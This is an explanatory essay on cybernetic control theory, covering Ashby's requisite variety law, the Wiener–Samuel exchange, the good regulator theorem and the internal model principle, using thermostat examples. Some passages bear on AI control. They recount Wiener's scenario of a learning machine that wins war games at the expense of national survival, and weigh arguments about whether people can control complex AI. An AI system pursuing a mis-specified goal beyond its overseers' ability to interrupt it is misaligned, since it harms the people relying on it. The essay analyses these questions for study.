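# Cybernetics and the control of machines more complex than their controllers' models

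## What it means to control a machine

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its oldest problems is how a person or a device can steer a machine without knowing most of what goes on inside it. Drivers routinely steer cars with only a rough idea of how the gearbox works, and operators keep chemical plants running without tracking the molecules. Sometimes control fails, and the machine does damage before anyone understands why. Mathematicians, engineers and psychologists have worked since the 1940s on why this kind of control works in some cases and fails in others, and the same question now recurs in arguments about whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

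### The parts of a control loop

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used the example of a water bath with a thermostat meant to keep the water between 36 and 37°C. The temperature is the essential variable, a quantity that must stay within set bounds for control to succeed. The tank of water is the controlled system, which engineers call the plant. Disturbances are events that would push the temperature out of bounds if left uncorrected, such as a cold draught, a jug of cold water, or a cold flask lowered into the tank. A thermometer serves as the sensor. The thermostat is the controller, which compares the reading with the range and picks an action, and the heater is the actuator, which carries it out.

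Other machines have the same parts but more variables. For an automatic pilot, the essential variables are yaw, pitch and roll, and the disturbances include gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers walking about.

Ashby called the controller a "regulator". He used "control" for something slightly different, the power to choose which outcome occurs, and he showed that this power can depend on regulation. If the thermostat holds the temperature set on the dial, the person who turns the dial decides how warm the water is. With a poor thermostat, draughts also affect the water's temperature.

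The loop does not set its own target range of 36 to 37°C. Ashby said explicitly that the goal has to come first and from outside, and he treats it as settled throughout his book. This is reasonable in a textbook on regulation, but it leaves out one way control can fail.

### Open loop, feedback and acting on the cause

Suppose the bath loses 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room. Holding the water at 36.5°C in a 20°C room then takes 10 × (36.5 − 20) = 165 watts.

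The simplest scheme is to set the heater to 165 watts and leave it there. Engineers call this open-loop control because the action follows a plan and does not change in response to measurements of the result. It works as long as the plan's assumptions hold, which here means the room must stay within half a degree of 20°C. If the room cools to 15°C, the water settles at 31.5°C.

Feedback means choosing the next action from a measurement of the result so far. Suppose a 300-watt heater warms a tank of water, and a thermostat switches it on below 36.2°C and off above 36.8°C. The heater runs about 55 percent of the time in a 20°C room and about 72 percent in a 15°C room, and the water stays in range in both. The thermostat needs no information about the room's temperature or how fast the tank loses heat. But if the room falls below 6°C, the water will drop out of range even with the heater on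 permanently.

Ashby called this regulation by error, because the controller acts on the deviation. The thermostat gets no signal about the cold flask until the water has begun to cool, so the regulation can't be perfect. Ashby argued that because the controller gets information about disturbances only from their effect on the temperature, it gets less information the better it holds the temperature still, and would get none if it held the temperature exactly constant. The scheme works in practice because harm usually comes in degrees. An animal passes through many stages of thirst before it dies, so there is time to correct the problem. The controller can therefore use the information in small errors to prevent large ones.

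The alternative is to act on the disturbance itself. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the information engineer Roger Conant and Ashby called this cause-controlled regulation and illustrated it with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, which is control by error. But if someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, a thermometer in its brain shows a rise with no fall before it, because nerves in the skin register the cold and the body responds before the blood can cool. The water bath could similarly have a switch on the door that turns up the heater whenever the door opens.

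Conant and Ashby considered control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since only control by cause can in principle remove all the variation. That ranking is right in principle, but control by cause needs a sensor for every disturbance that matters and a correct figure for the effect of each. The door switch, for example, does not respond to a cold flask. Control by cause must also act in time, as in Ashby's example of a mouse that has to reach its hole before the cat's claws strike. Control by error can correct disturbances that nobody anticipated, provided they show up slowly enough in the measured quantity, and the cow keeps its error-controlled centre as a reserve.

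### Variety and models

Ashby used variety, the number of distinguishable states or actions, to measure how much a controller has to deal with. A heater that is either on or off has a variety of two, or one bit on a logarithmic scale. One with eight power settings has a variety of eight, or three bits. A good controller stops the variety of the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the disturbances.

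The variety appears instead in the controller's actions. In the example above, the heater ran 55 percent of the time in one room and 72 percent in the other. Likewise, a driver on a winding lane keeps the distance to the verge almost constant by turning the wheel a great deal. Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, describes how much variety a controller's actions need.

A model is a representation that links the states of a system to what a controller does or expects. "Ten watts per degree" is a model of the water bath. It leaves out the currents in the water, evaporation and the shape of the tank, but it is enough to hold the temperature in a steady room. The thermostat depends on even less, only that switching on the heater warms the water. If someone replaced the heater with a chiller, the same thermostat would keep driving the water further out of range.

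Every working model is simpler than its object. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why in a 1945 paper, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arturo Rosenblueth*. They wrote that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp and control without abstraction, which means replacing that part with a model "of similar but simpler structure". A model that kept every detail would be as hard to grasp as the thing itself.

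Saying exactly what counts as a model is harder. Conant and Ashby moved from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, then to a subway map on which only the connections are correct. They found no natural line where models stop. The subway map is a useful example because passengers can change trains with it but would get badly lost if they used it to walk.

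### From gun-laying to Wiener's warning

Cybernetics began with a machine that had to work from a very incomplete model. An anti-aircraft shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to aim where the aircraft will be. The historian Sungook Hong writes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that Wiener devised cybernetics to deal with the anti-aircraft predictor, a hybrid of people and machinery. The predictor extrapolated from the statistics of many earlier flight paths, with no account of what the pilot was thinking.

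Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) named the field and extended the idea of control by feedback to animals, so that it covered both a person reaching for something and a torpedo following a ship. Ashby's textbook followed eight years later. He wanted principles for restoring a sick patient to health, and described the patient as a system "of fearful complexity".

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His main example was an IBM checkers program. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the pieces gained and the freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped to review the record of past games and work out which weights best fitted the games that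 were won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it.

One of Wiener's two arguments about such machines is that people may understand them too late to control them. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand anything they build, but they may do so well after the machine has finished its task. In that case, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before stopping the car.

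Wiener also argued that a working off switch is not enough to stop a machine, because someone has to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they no longer sense the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

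Wiener combined the two arguments, but his examples illustrate separate problems. The bottle factory runs slowly enough that its owner has six months to act, which is plenty of time, but the owner has no count of unsold stock. The sorcerer's apprentice has the opposite problem. He can see the water rising but doesn't know the word that stops the broom, and Wiener remarked that he might have drowned while looking it up. In control-loop terms, the owner lacks a sensor, while the boy lacks an actuator he can use in time. These faults need different repairs, and slowing the machine down would help the boy much more than the factory owner.

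Wiener concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He imagined a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and is trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points. Ashby's book had set this failure aside by taking the goal as settled.

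### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes his remark "Wiener to the contrary" on this point. Samuel held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. To think otherwise, he argued, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

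The claim is odd coming from Samuel, whose own paper reported that the program learned to outplay him in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of quantities that might matter, but he did not know how much weight each should have or even whether it should count for or against a move. He therefore could not have written down the weights beforehand. To defend his claim, he has to count whatever follows from his instructions as something he put in. On that assumption he is right, and he has shown where the machine's goal came from, but not that anyone could foresee a bad result. The bottle factory fits his account because the owner asked for maximum productivity and the machine delivered it.

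Wiener also made the questionable assumption that people don't control a machine if they can't foresee its moves. He wrote that learning programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, and his evidence was that they win and that their tactics surprise people. But Samuel could lose to his checkers program and still control it, because he could stop it whenever he liked and its moves could affect only the game.

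Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". The two seem to have been closer than either admitted, since in the same comments Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's two arguments of 1960 require nothing more than that, because a machine with no will of its own can still run too fast for its owner, or keep running without giving the owner any useful information.

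### Predicting a machine and bounding its results

Predicting a machine means stating what it will do, to some accuracy and for some time ahead. Bounding its results means stating that the essential variables will stay within their limits whichever of many things it does. Ashby stated the second idea exactly, using the example of a cat and a mouse. The mouse's possible states are M₁ to Mₙ, and it is alive in the first k of them. C(Mᵢ) is the state in which an encounter with the cat leaves a mouse that started in Mᵢ. The mouse always survives if C(M₁) through C(Mₖ) all lie among M₁ to Mₖ. The condition allows the mouse to end up in any of those k states, including one in which it has lost an ear.

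A person can know what a machine will do without knowing that the result will be acceptable, or the other way around. The owner of the water bath can rely on its temperature, though nobody can say whether the heater will be on at three o'clock tomorrow, because that depends on who opens the door. Anyone could have forecast the bottle factory's output almost to the bottle, but the factory still ruined its owner.

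Predictability also depends on what the observer knows. Ashby described a computer that draws on a tape of random numbers. Its output is indeterminate to an observer who can't see the tape, but fully determined to one who has a copy. A device that cuts off any output above a set limit would work equally well for both.

A bound holds only for a certain range of disturbances. The thermostat's owner doesn't need to track each draught, but has to know that the room won't fall below 6°C, that the heater delivers 300 watts and that the thermometer reads correctly. These facts are less detailed than those a forecast needs, but people can still get them wrong.

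## How many different responses a controller needs

A thermostat has only two responses, heater on and heater off, yet it holds a water bath at a steady temperature despite draughts, cold flasks and open doors. Ashby wanted to know when so few responses are enough, and his answer, the law of requisite variety, is a theorem about rectangular tables. His proof supports a much weaker claim than the often-quoted version of the law, in which a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls.

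### Ashby's game

Two players sit in front of a table of letters that both can see. D, for disturbance, picks a row. R, for regulator, sees which row D picked and then picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome. R wins if it is the letter he wants. In Ashby's first table, with three rows and three columns, the letters fall so conveniently that R can force any of the three outcomes whatever D does. The table he used to derive the law gives D nine moves and R only three:

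| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | f | f | k |
| D2 | k | e | f |
| D3 | m | k | a |
| D4 | b | b | b |
| D5 | c | q | c |
| D6 | h | h | m |
| D7 | j | d | d |
| D8 | a | p | j |
| D9 | l | n | h |

No letter occurs twice in the same column, so if R always answers α, the nine disturbances produce nine different outcomes and D alone determines which one occurs. To get fewer outcomes, R has to choose different columns for different disturbances so that several end in the same letter. Each letter occurs at most once in each of the three columns, so it can be the outcome of at most three disturbances, and the nine disturbances must produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. With r rows, c columns and no repeats within a column, R can never get the number of outcomes below r/c.

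Three is only a lower bound on the number of outcomes, and in this table R can't reach it. Rows D2, D4, D5, D7 and D9 share no letters with one another, so they alone produce five different outcomes. Five is also the fewest R can achieve across the whole table, by getting k in the first three rows, b in D4, c in D5, h in D6 and D9, and j in D7 and D8. Ashby's proof assumes that the letters are arranged as favourably as possible, and here they aren't. So a controller can have enough responses by the law's count and still fail because those responses don't produce the outcomes it needs.

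The rules of the game also favour the controller, because R sees the disturbance before he moves and finishes moving before the outcome starts to form. A thermostat has neither advantage. Since the floor holds even for R, it also holds for any controller that learns less about the disturbance or learns it later. No new device can avoid the floor, because it is a fact about how things can be arranged. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

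### The same law in bits

On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the example, subtracting about 1.6 bits of response from about 3.2 bits of disturbance leaves about 1.6 bits, or three outcomes. Each extra bit of response can at best halve the number of outcomes. Ashby's slogan for this was "variety can destroy variety".

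Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century disturbance alike. Ashby therefore proved a second version using entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, which takes account of how often each event occurs. Write H(D) for the uncertainty about the disturbance, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. E is the outcome. The rule against repeats in a column becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that under a fixed response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof takes three steps:

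- H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint uncertainty of D and R.
- The right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), by the rule just given.
- That is at most H(R) + H(E), because knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome.

Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) identifies the quantity in brackets as the mutual information between response and disturbance, which measures how much the controller's moves depend on what is disturbing the machine. A heater that switches on and off at random has one bit of variety but zero mutual information with the draughts, so it removes none of the uncertainty they cause. If a fixed rule sets the response from the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the floor is H(D) − H(R).

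The two versions can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose one of nine disturbances accounts for 99 percent of cases and the other eight share the last 1 percent equally. The entropy of the disturbances is about 0.11 bits, so for a controller with two responses the entropy version rules out nothing. Under the counting version, the controller still can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below five. The entropy is suitable for judging average performance, but the count is necessary when even a single bad outcome is unacceptable.

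### Disturbances that need no response

In the examples so far, each disturbance needed its own response, but often one response can deal with several. In another of Ashby's tables, one column contains a, a, a, a, b. If the goal is a and D never plays the fifth row, R can choose that column every time, so one response deals with all four remaining disturbances.

To put this into the formula, Ashby supposed that each outcome occurs k times in a column instead of once. A single outcome can then serve k rows in each of the c columns, and the law becomes

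V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

(The book prints log V_R here, which must be a slip, since V_R is already a logarithm.) The middle term is the variety that the controlled system itself absorbs. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of bites and blows nearly harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. Designers can often choose how much variety the system absorbs. For example, if someone pours a litre of water at 6.5°C into a 10-litre bath at 36.5°C, the temperature drops to 33.8°C and the heater has to raise it again. In a 100-litre bath it drops only to 36.2°C, which is still in range.

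The controller may also need fewer responses if more than one outcome is acceptable. With m acceptable outcomes, it needs at least r/(k × m) responses. Suppose a machine has a million distinguishable disturbances, 50 outcomes are acceptable, and under any one response each outcome results from 10,000 disturbances. The controller then needs at least 1,000,000 / (10,000 × 50) = 2 responses, as many as a thermostat has.

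### The controller as a channel

Ashby restated the law as a limit on communication, in which a controller's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information from the disturbance to the machine. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, he recalled that he found the law before he saw its relation to a theorem of Shannon's. According to that theorem, a second channel carrying corrections to a noisy message can remove only as much noise as its capacity allows. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the controller, and the message is a constant, such as "36.5°C" all day long.

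One of his exercises shows how easily a channel can fall short of the capacity needed. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or 10 million in total. Ten signallers bring him reports, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter, which gives him only 576,000 bits a day. Even with perfect intelligence he could not match the enemy's variety, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

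On a ship's bridge, by contrast, the telegraph to the engine room can set one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second, which makes about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to control the ship, so Ashby expects the reader to conclude that the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it normally amount to no more than that rate, however complicated the sea may be.

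Changing the target uses capacity too. In another exercise, a controller receives new targets at 20 bits a second, while a disturbance arrives at 5 bits a second, 2 of which pass through the machine to the outcome. The controller needs at least 2 bits a second of information about the disturbance and 20 about the targets, so its link to the machine must carry at least 22 bits a second. Control engineers later proved a related limit, the data-rate theorem, for machines that move further and further from their set point unless corrected.

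### Controlling a very large system

Ashby held that the variety of the disturbances, rather than size itself, is usually what makes it difficult to control systems much larger than their controllers, such as economies, ecosystems and brains. Size and variety tend to go together, because every extra part may start in an unknown state and may let in influences from outside. But if a thousand parts always start in the same state and nothing outside affects them, they add no variety.

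If the controller still falls short, it can lower its standards. Ashby called this "somewhat trivial", but its effect can be large, since accepting fifty outcomes instead of one divides the necessary number of responses by fifty. The general, for example, might settle for holding one town. He could also increase his capacity, which would take about 174 signallers working at the same rate and some 28 people dictating orders. Ashby mentioned both options briefly before turning to the case he found more interesting, in which control is possible even though it appears impossible.

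Control can still be possible if the disturbances show a constraint, which makes their real variety smaller than it first appears. Ten rooms that can each be too hot or too cold have 1,024 possible patterns. If the weather heats and cools them all together, only two patterns ever occur, and a single switch is enough. The general's ten million bits would shrink in the same way if the enemy divisions had to keep to the roads. Ashby wrote that for a controller with fixed capacity and no other way out, discovering a constraint is its "only hope". But the constraint has to keep holding. If someone leaves a window open in one room, that room may need heat when the others don't, and a single switch can't provide it.

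Constraints also help the people who design controllers. Ashby considered a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, and a designer who wants one particular combination. There are about 10^70 combinations, too many to try one by one. If the machine has separate parts, so that the designer can check each input on its own, 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials are enough. Ashby thought this separateness is so common that people hardly notice it. Without it, turning a page might change the lights and move the table, and he doubted that any organised life could survive.

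### Repetition

Repetition is the constraint Ashby worked out most fully. Suppose three things can happen to the water bath: a draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or someone puts a cold object in it. Each has a different correct response. If 400 such events occur in a year, they can arrive in 3^400 different sequences, a number with 191 digits. A controller that responds correctly to every event must be able to produce at least 3^400 different sequences of responses.

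A device with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, will produce the right sequence of responses in any year, because each event triggers its response as it occurs. Nobody has to write out a plan for each possible year, which would be impossible. The law still holds for the whole year, since the three rules can generate 3^400 response sequences to meet the 3^400 disturbance sequences. Three rules are enough only if the right response to a disturbance, such as a draught, is the same whatever came before it. If the response also depended on the previous event, the device would need up to nine rules.

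Success over a year has to be defined separately from success against a single disturbance. In Ashby's examples, a person who wins on one of three lottery tickets has done well, but a person tried for three murders and acquitted of only one has not. A controller whose essential variables include someone's life has to succeed every time, as the defendant does. If a bath handles each disturbance correctly 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 2 percent chance of handling 400 without an error.

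### Amplification

Because disturbances repeat, the person responsible for regulation can build a device to do it. Ashby supposed that a bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling, which adds up to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If designing and building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the thermostat amplifies that work about 36 times in a year. The 1,000 is a made-up figure, but people make the same comparison when they decide whether a machine is worth building.

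Ashby compared the law to the conservation of energy. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a lever because the engine supplies the energy that the driver's arm does not. Amplified regulation likewise needs an outside supply. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They can't do it by running from room to room and turning the controls, but they may manage it as mechanics who maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Each conditioner gets the temperature from its own room, so that information never has to pass through a mechanic.

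The mechanics still have to satisfy the law, but the disturbances they face are now breakdowns instead of changes in the weather. If each conditioner fails once in a hundred days, each man has about one repair a day. If a heatwave stops 500 conditioners in one afternoon, the amplification is gone, and the twenty men again face more variety than they can handle.

Ashby seems to have overlooked amplification when he remarked, a few chapters earlier, that by his law Hitler's control over Germany was only one man-power. That may be true of what Hitler could see and order in person, but a ruler who picks officials to regulate for him is like the mechanics, so the figure is a poor guide to how tightly the regime controlled the country.

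### Matching at each scale

Ashby counts disturbances and responses without considering their size. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) raises two objections to this. A large machine need not respond to a microscopic difference in its surroundings, and a large enough force may overcome every response the machine has. Ashby could answer the first objection with his log k. The second problem would appear in his table as a row with no acceptable letter, but counting the rows and columns would not reveal it. For example, the 300-watt heater fails when the room drops below 6°C, and giving it a thousand settings between 0 and 300 watts would greatly increase its variety without helping. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) therefore calls for a law in which larger changes require larger-scale responses.

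Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam proved such a law in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). They treat the controller as a set of components, each paired with the part of the environment it has to respond to. The controller matches its environment if the state of each component determines the state of its partner. Roughly, information has scale n if n components share it. With two components, the complexity is their joint entropy at scale 1 and their mutual information at scale 2. With more components, the analyst repeatedly divides them into smaller groups, and each division adds the mutual information between the two new groups as the complexity at the next scale.

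They prove that a controller that matches its environment has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale, provided the analyst divides both the same way. This is because if each group of the controller's components identifies the state of its own part of the environment, any information that two parts of the environment share must also be shared by the two corresponding groups.

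Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate matching with two thermostats in two rooms. Suppose each thermostat is on half the time and each room needs heat half the time:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostats that switch independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Thermostats that switch together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Rooms that need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

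Independent thermostats have 2 bits of variety in total, and rooms that need heat together require only 1, so by Ashby's count the thermostats have more than enough. At scale 2, however, the rooms require 1 bit and the thermostats have none. Half the time exactly one heater is on, which is never what the rooms need. Thermostats that switch together fail in the opposite case, when the rooms need heat independently. Thermostats can coordinate without a wire between them, because if each one responds to its own room, they will switch together whenever the rooms cool together.

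Every row of the table adds up to 2 bits. This illustrates what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule: the complexities at all scales add up to the sum of the components' individual entropies. Coordination therefore involves a trade-off, since parts that move together can't also move separately. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, use the human body as an example. Muscle fibres pull together to catch a baseball, while immune cells act mostly on their own to fight bacteria, and neither can do what the other does. Norman and Bar-Yam also argue that small, independent military units suit small and varied threats. That may be so, but they support it by analogy, without measuring the complexity of any army or threat. Like Ashby's law, the multi-scale theorem can be used to prove that a controller will fail, but not that it will succeed.

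### Must a controller be as complex as its machine?

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) generalises Ashby's law into the rule that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. *Complexity Control* (2024) attributes a similar rule to Ashby himself. Some arguments that people cannot control highly capable AI start from this rule.

If complexity means everything there is to know about a machine, the rule is false. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that a gas has more small-scale complexity than a human body made of the same atoms. Yet a simple valve can keep the gas's pressure within bounds. Norman and Bar-Yam note that a robot can catch a baseball without any information about the vibrations of its atoms. The ship's crew manage with about 6 bits a second. In each case, almost all the complexity comes from differences that don't require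 different responses, and Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say explicitly that such differences don't count.

The rule holds for a narrower task. If every disturbance needs its own response and only one outcome is acceptable, k and m are both 1, and the controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. The 2014 paper's example is of this kind. A robot that handles four types of screw has to distinguish six situations after someone adds two new types. The rule would also hold for anyone who wanted to dictate every detail of what a machine does. *Complexity Control* illustrates the law with the observation that an audience takes in a speaker's manner more than the words. This doesn't seem to be an example of the law, since it involves no disturbance, no response and no quantity to keep within bounds.

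Ashby took the table as given, but anyone applying the law to a real machine has to fill it in first. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) remarks that the law depends largely on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications depend on this too. Ashby allowed a good deal of freedom in the counting. If the machine is noisy, the analyst should count the noise as a disturbance, and if nobody knows the machine's starting state, each possible starting state counts as well. A railway signalman in fog has the second problem, because he knows about the fog but not where the trains are.

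It is easy to overestimate or underestimate how many responses a controller needs. Someone who counts every internal difference in a complex machine will set the minimum far too high, and may conclude that control is impossible when two responses would be enough. The minimum will be too low if they count only the disturbances seen so far, and they may then trust a controller that has no response to the next one. Even with a complete table of disturbances and responses, a controller can fail by picking the wrong response. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem concerns whether picking the right one requires a model of the machine.

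## Whether a controller must contain a model of the machine

Conant and Ashby argued in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, for the claim in its title. They thought their theorem obliged designers to build models, and that neurologists could learn from it what a brain has to do. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists and roboticists who still cite the theorem as proof that good control needs an internal model. Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than that. Later theorems do show that a controller must contain a model, but only for tasks harder than keeping a bath warm.

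### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a single act of regulation. The controlled system is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The controller sees the state and picks a response, possibly at random. The state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby called a controller optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

Suppose a water bath stands in a room that is still half the time, sunny a quarter of the time and draughty a quarter of the time. The heater has three settings, and the water ends up cold, right or hot:

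| Room | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still (1/2) | cold | right | right |
| Sunny (1/4) | right | hot | hot |
| Draughty (1/4) | cold | cold | right |

A controller might pick "off" in the sun and "high" in a still room, and toss a coin between "low" and "high" in a draught. The water is then right 7/8 of the time and cold 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.54 bits. "Right" is already the more likely outcome, so making it even more likely makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers its entropy. The controller can do this by favouring "high" in a draught. If it always picks "high" there, the entropy falls to zero.

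Conant and Ashby's lemma generalises this step. An optimal controller can vary its response in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. If the responses led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so the controller wouldn't be optimal. In the still room it can choose randomly between "low" and "high", since both keep the water right.

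Conant and Ashby got from the lemma to the theorem by removing the random choice between equivalent responses. For each state, they picked one of these responses and always used it, which makes the response a function h of the state. They called the result the simplest optimal controller, and a model in the sense that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". If the probabilities of the states drift over time, h may have to change too.

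Two such functions exist for the bath. One gives "low" for a still room, so anyone watching the heater can tell which of the three states the room is in. The other gives "high" for both still and draughty rooms, so the heater shows only whether the room is sunny. Under the theorem, the two are equally good and equally simple, even though the second "model" does not distinguish still rooms from draughty ones.

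The function can even be constant. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal controller, and its angle is a function of the hole's position, but it doesn't model the hole in any interesting sense. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an outcome is good. If the bath's heater had a fourth setting that made the water hot in every room, a controller stuck on that setting would reach zero entropy and pass the test.

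### Objections to the title

The word "every" in the title is wrong by Conant and Ashby's own account. They noted that a controller that makes some choices at random, where the choice doesn't affect the outcome, is just as successful without being a model, and called such controllers "unnecessarily complex". They proved only that if good controllers exist, at least one of them is a function of the state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) credit John Baez and John Wentworth, in blog posts from 2016 and 2021 respectively, with noticing that the title claims more than the proof establishes. Thobani doubts that the controller without randomness is the simplest, since it may take more work to build than one with a little randomness.

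Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original Good Regulator paper may have the "most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In the proof, the controller receives the system's state directly, whereas people normally build a model to reconstruct something they can't see from evidence they can. A device that copied the state straight to its output would count as a model of an arbitrarily complicated system.

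Wentworth showed how to remove this flaw. In the repaired argument, the controller sees only an input from which the state could in principle be worked out, such as a set of gauge readings. The best noise-free controller's response still depends only on the state, so it behaves as if it first worked out the state and then chose. But a printed table that lists a response for each set of readings would behave the same way without working anything out, so the argument describes what a good controller does but leaves open what is inside it.

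### When a controller has to store a model

Wentworth then asked what would force a controller to contain a model, and gave four conditions. First, the controller makes the decisions that maximise expected utility. Second, its information arrives in two batches, so it has to keep something from the first until the second comes. Third, storage is limited, so it keeps as little as it can. Fourth, the second batch can set many different tasks, varied enough that any two different states of knowledge call for different decisions in at least one task.

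Suppose a controller measures a pump's vibration in the morning and receives the pump's job in the afternoon. Depending on the reading, the probability that the pump is worn is 10, 40 or 80 percent. On an ordinary job, running a sound pump gains one unit and running a worn one loses one unit, so the controller should run the pump if the probability of wear is below 50 percent. If every job were ordinary, the controller could store a single bit, "run" or "don't run", without recording whether the probability was 10 or 40 percent.

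Suppose there is also a delicate job, on which a worn pump loses three units. The controller should accept this job only if the probability of wear is below 25 percent. At 10 percent it should accept both jobs, at 40 percent only the ordinary one, and at 80 percent neither. It has to store which of these three cases applies because the job isn't known in the morning. Two vibration readings that both imply 40 percent lead to the same decisions on every job, so a controller that stores as little as possible gives them the same label.

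The stored label therefore corresponds one-to-one with the probability of wear. More generally, Wentworth proved that under his conditions the stored information must be equivalent to the posterior, the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch of evidence. Most people would accept that as a model, but it can be very small. In this example it is one of three labels and contains nothing about the pump's bearings or impeller.

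Few real controllers make perfect decisions with the least possible memory, so the exact result describes an ideal case. The condition on tasks seems to matter most. An ordinary thermostat has one task and a fresh temperature reading whenever it acts, so the argument does not imply that it must store more than whether the heater is on.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers reached a similar idea in a different way. In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published the internal model principle for linear systems. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) explains the idea informally: to follow a changing signal well, a controller needs a built-in model of whatever process produces that signal. The same reasoning applies to disturbances it must cancel.

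The bath loses 10 watts for each degree it is warmer than the room, so it needs 165 watts to stay at 36.5°C in a 20°C room. Suppose a controller supplies 165 watts plus 40 watts for each degree the water is below 36.5°C. If the room cools to 15°C, the water settles at 35.5°C, where 205 watts flow in and 205 leak out. Raising the 40 watts per degree to 90 halves the error to 0.5°C. No finite figure can eliminate the error, because the controller supplies more than 165 watts only when the water is below 36.5°C.

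A controller with an integrator also keeps a running total. Each minute it adds an amount proportional to the current error to the total, and it adds the total to the heater's power. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. If the adjustments are gentle enough for the temperature to settle, it settles at exactly 36.5°C, with the total at 50 watts, which is the extra heat the bath loses in the colder room.

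Once the error is zero, the integrator's total stays at 50 watts without further input, just as the room stays at 15°C. The integrator therefore reproduces the way the disturbance behaves, and this is the internal model. It contains the assumption that the disturbance is constant and a figure for its current effect, but not the room's temperature or the reason the room is cold.

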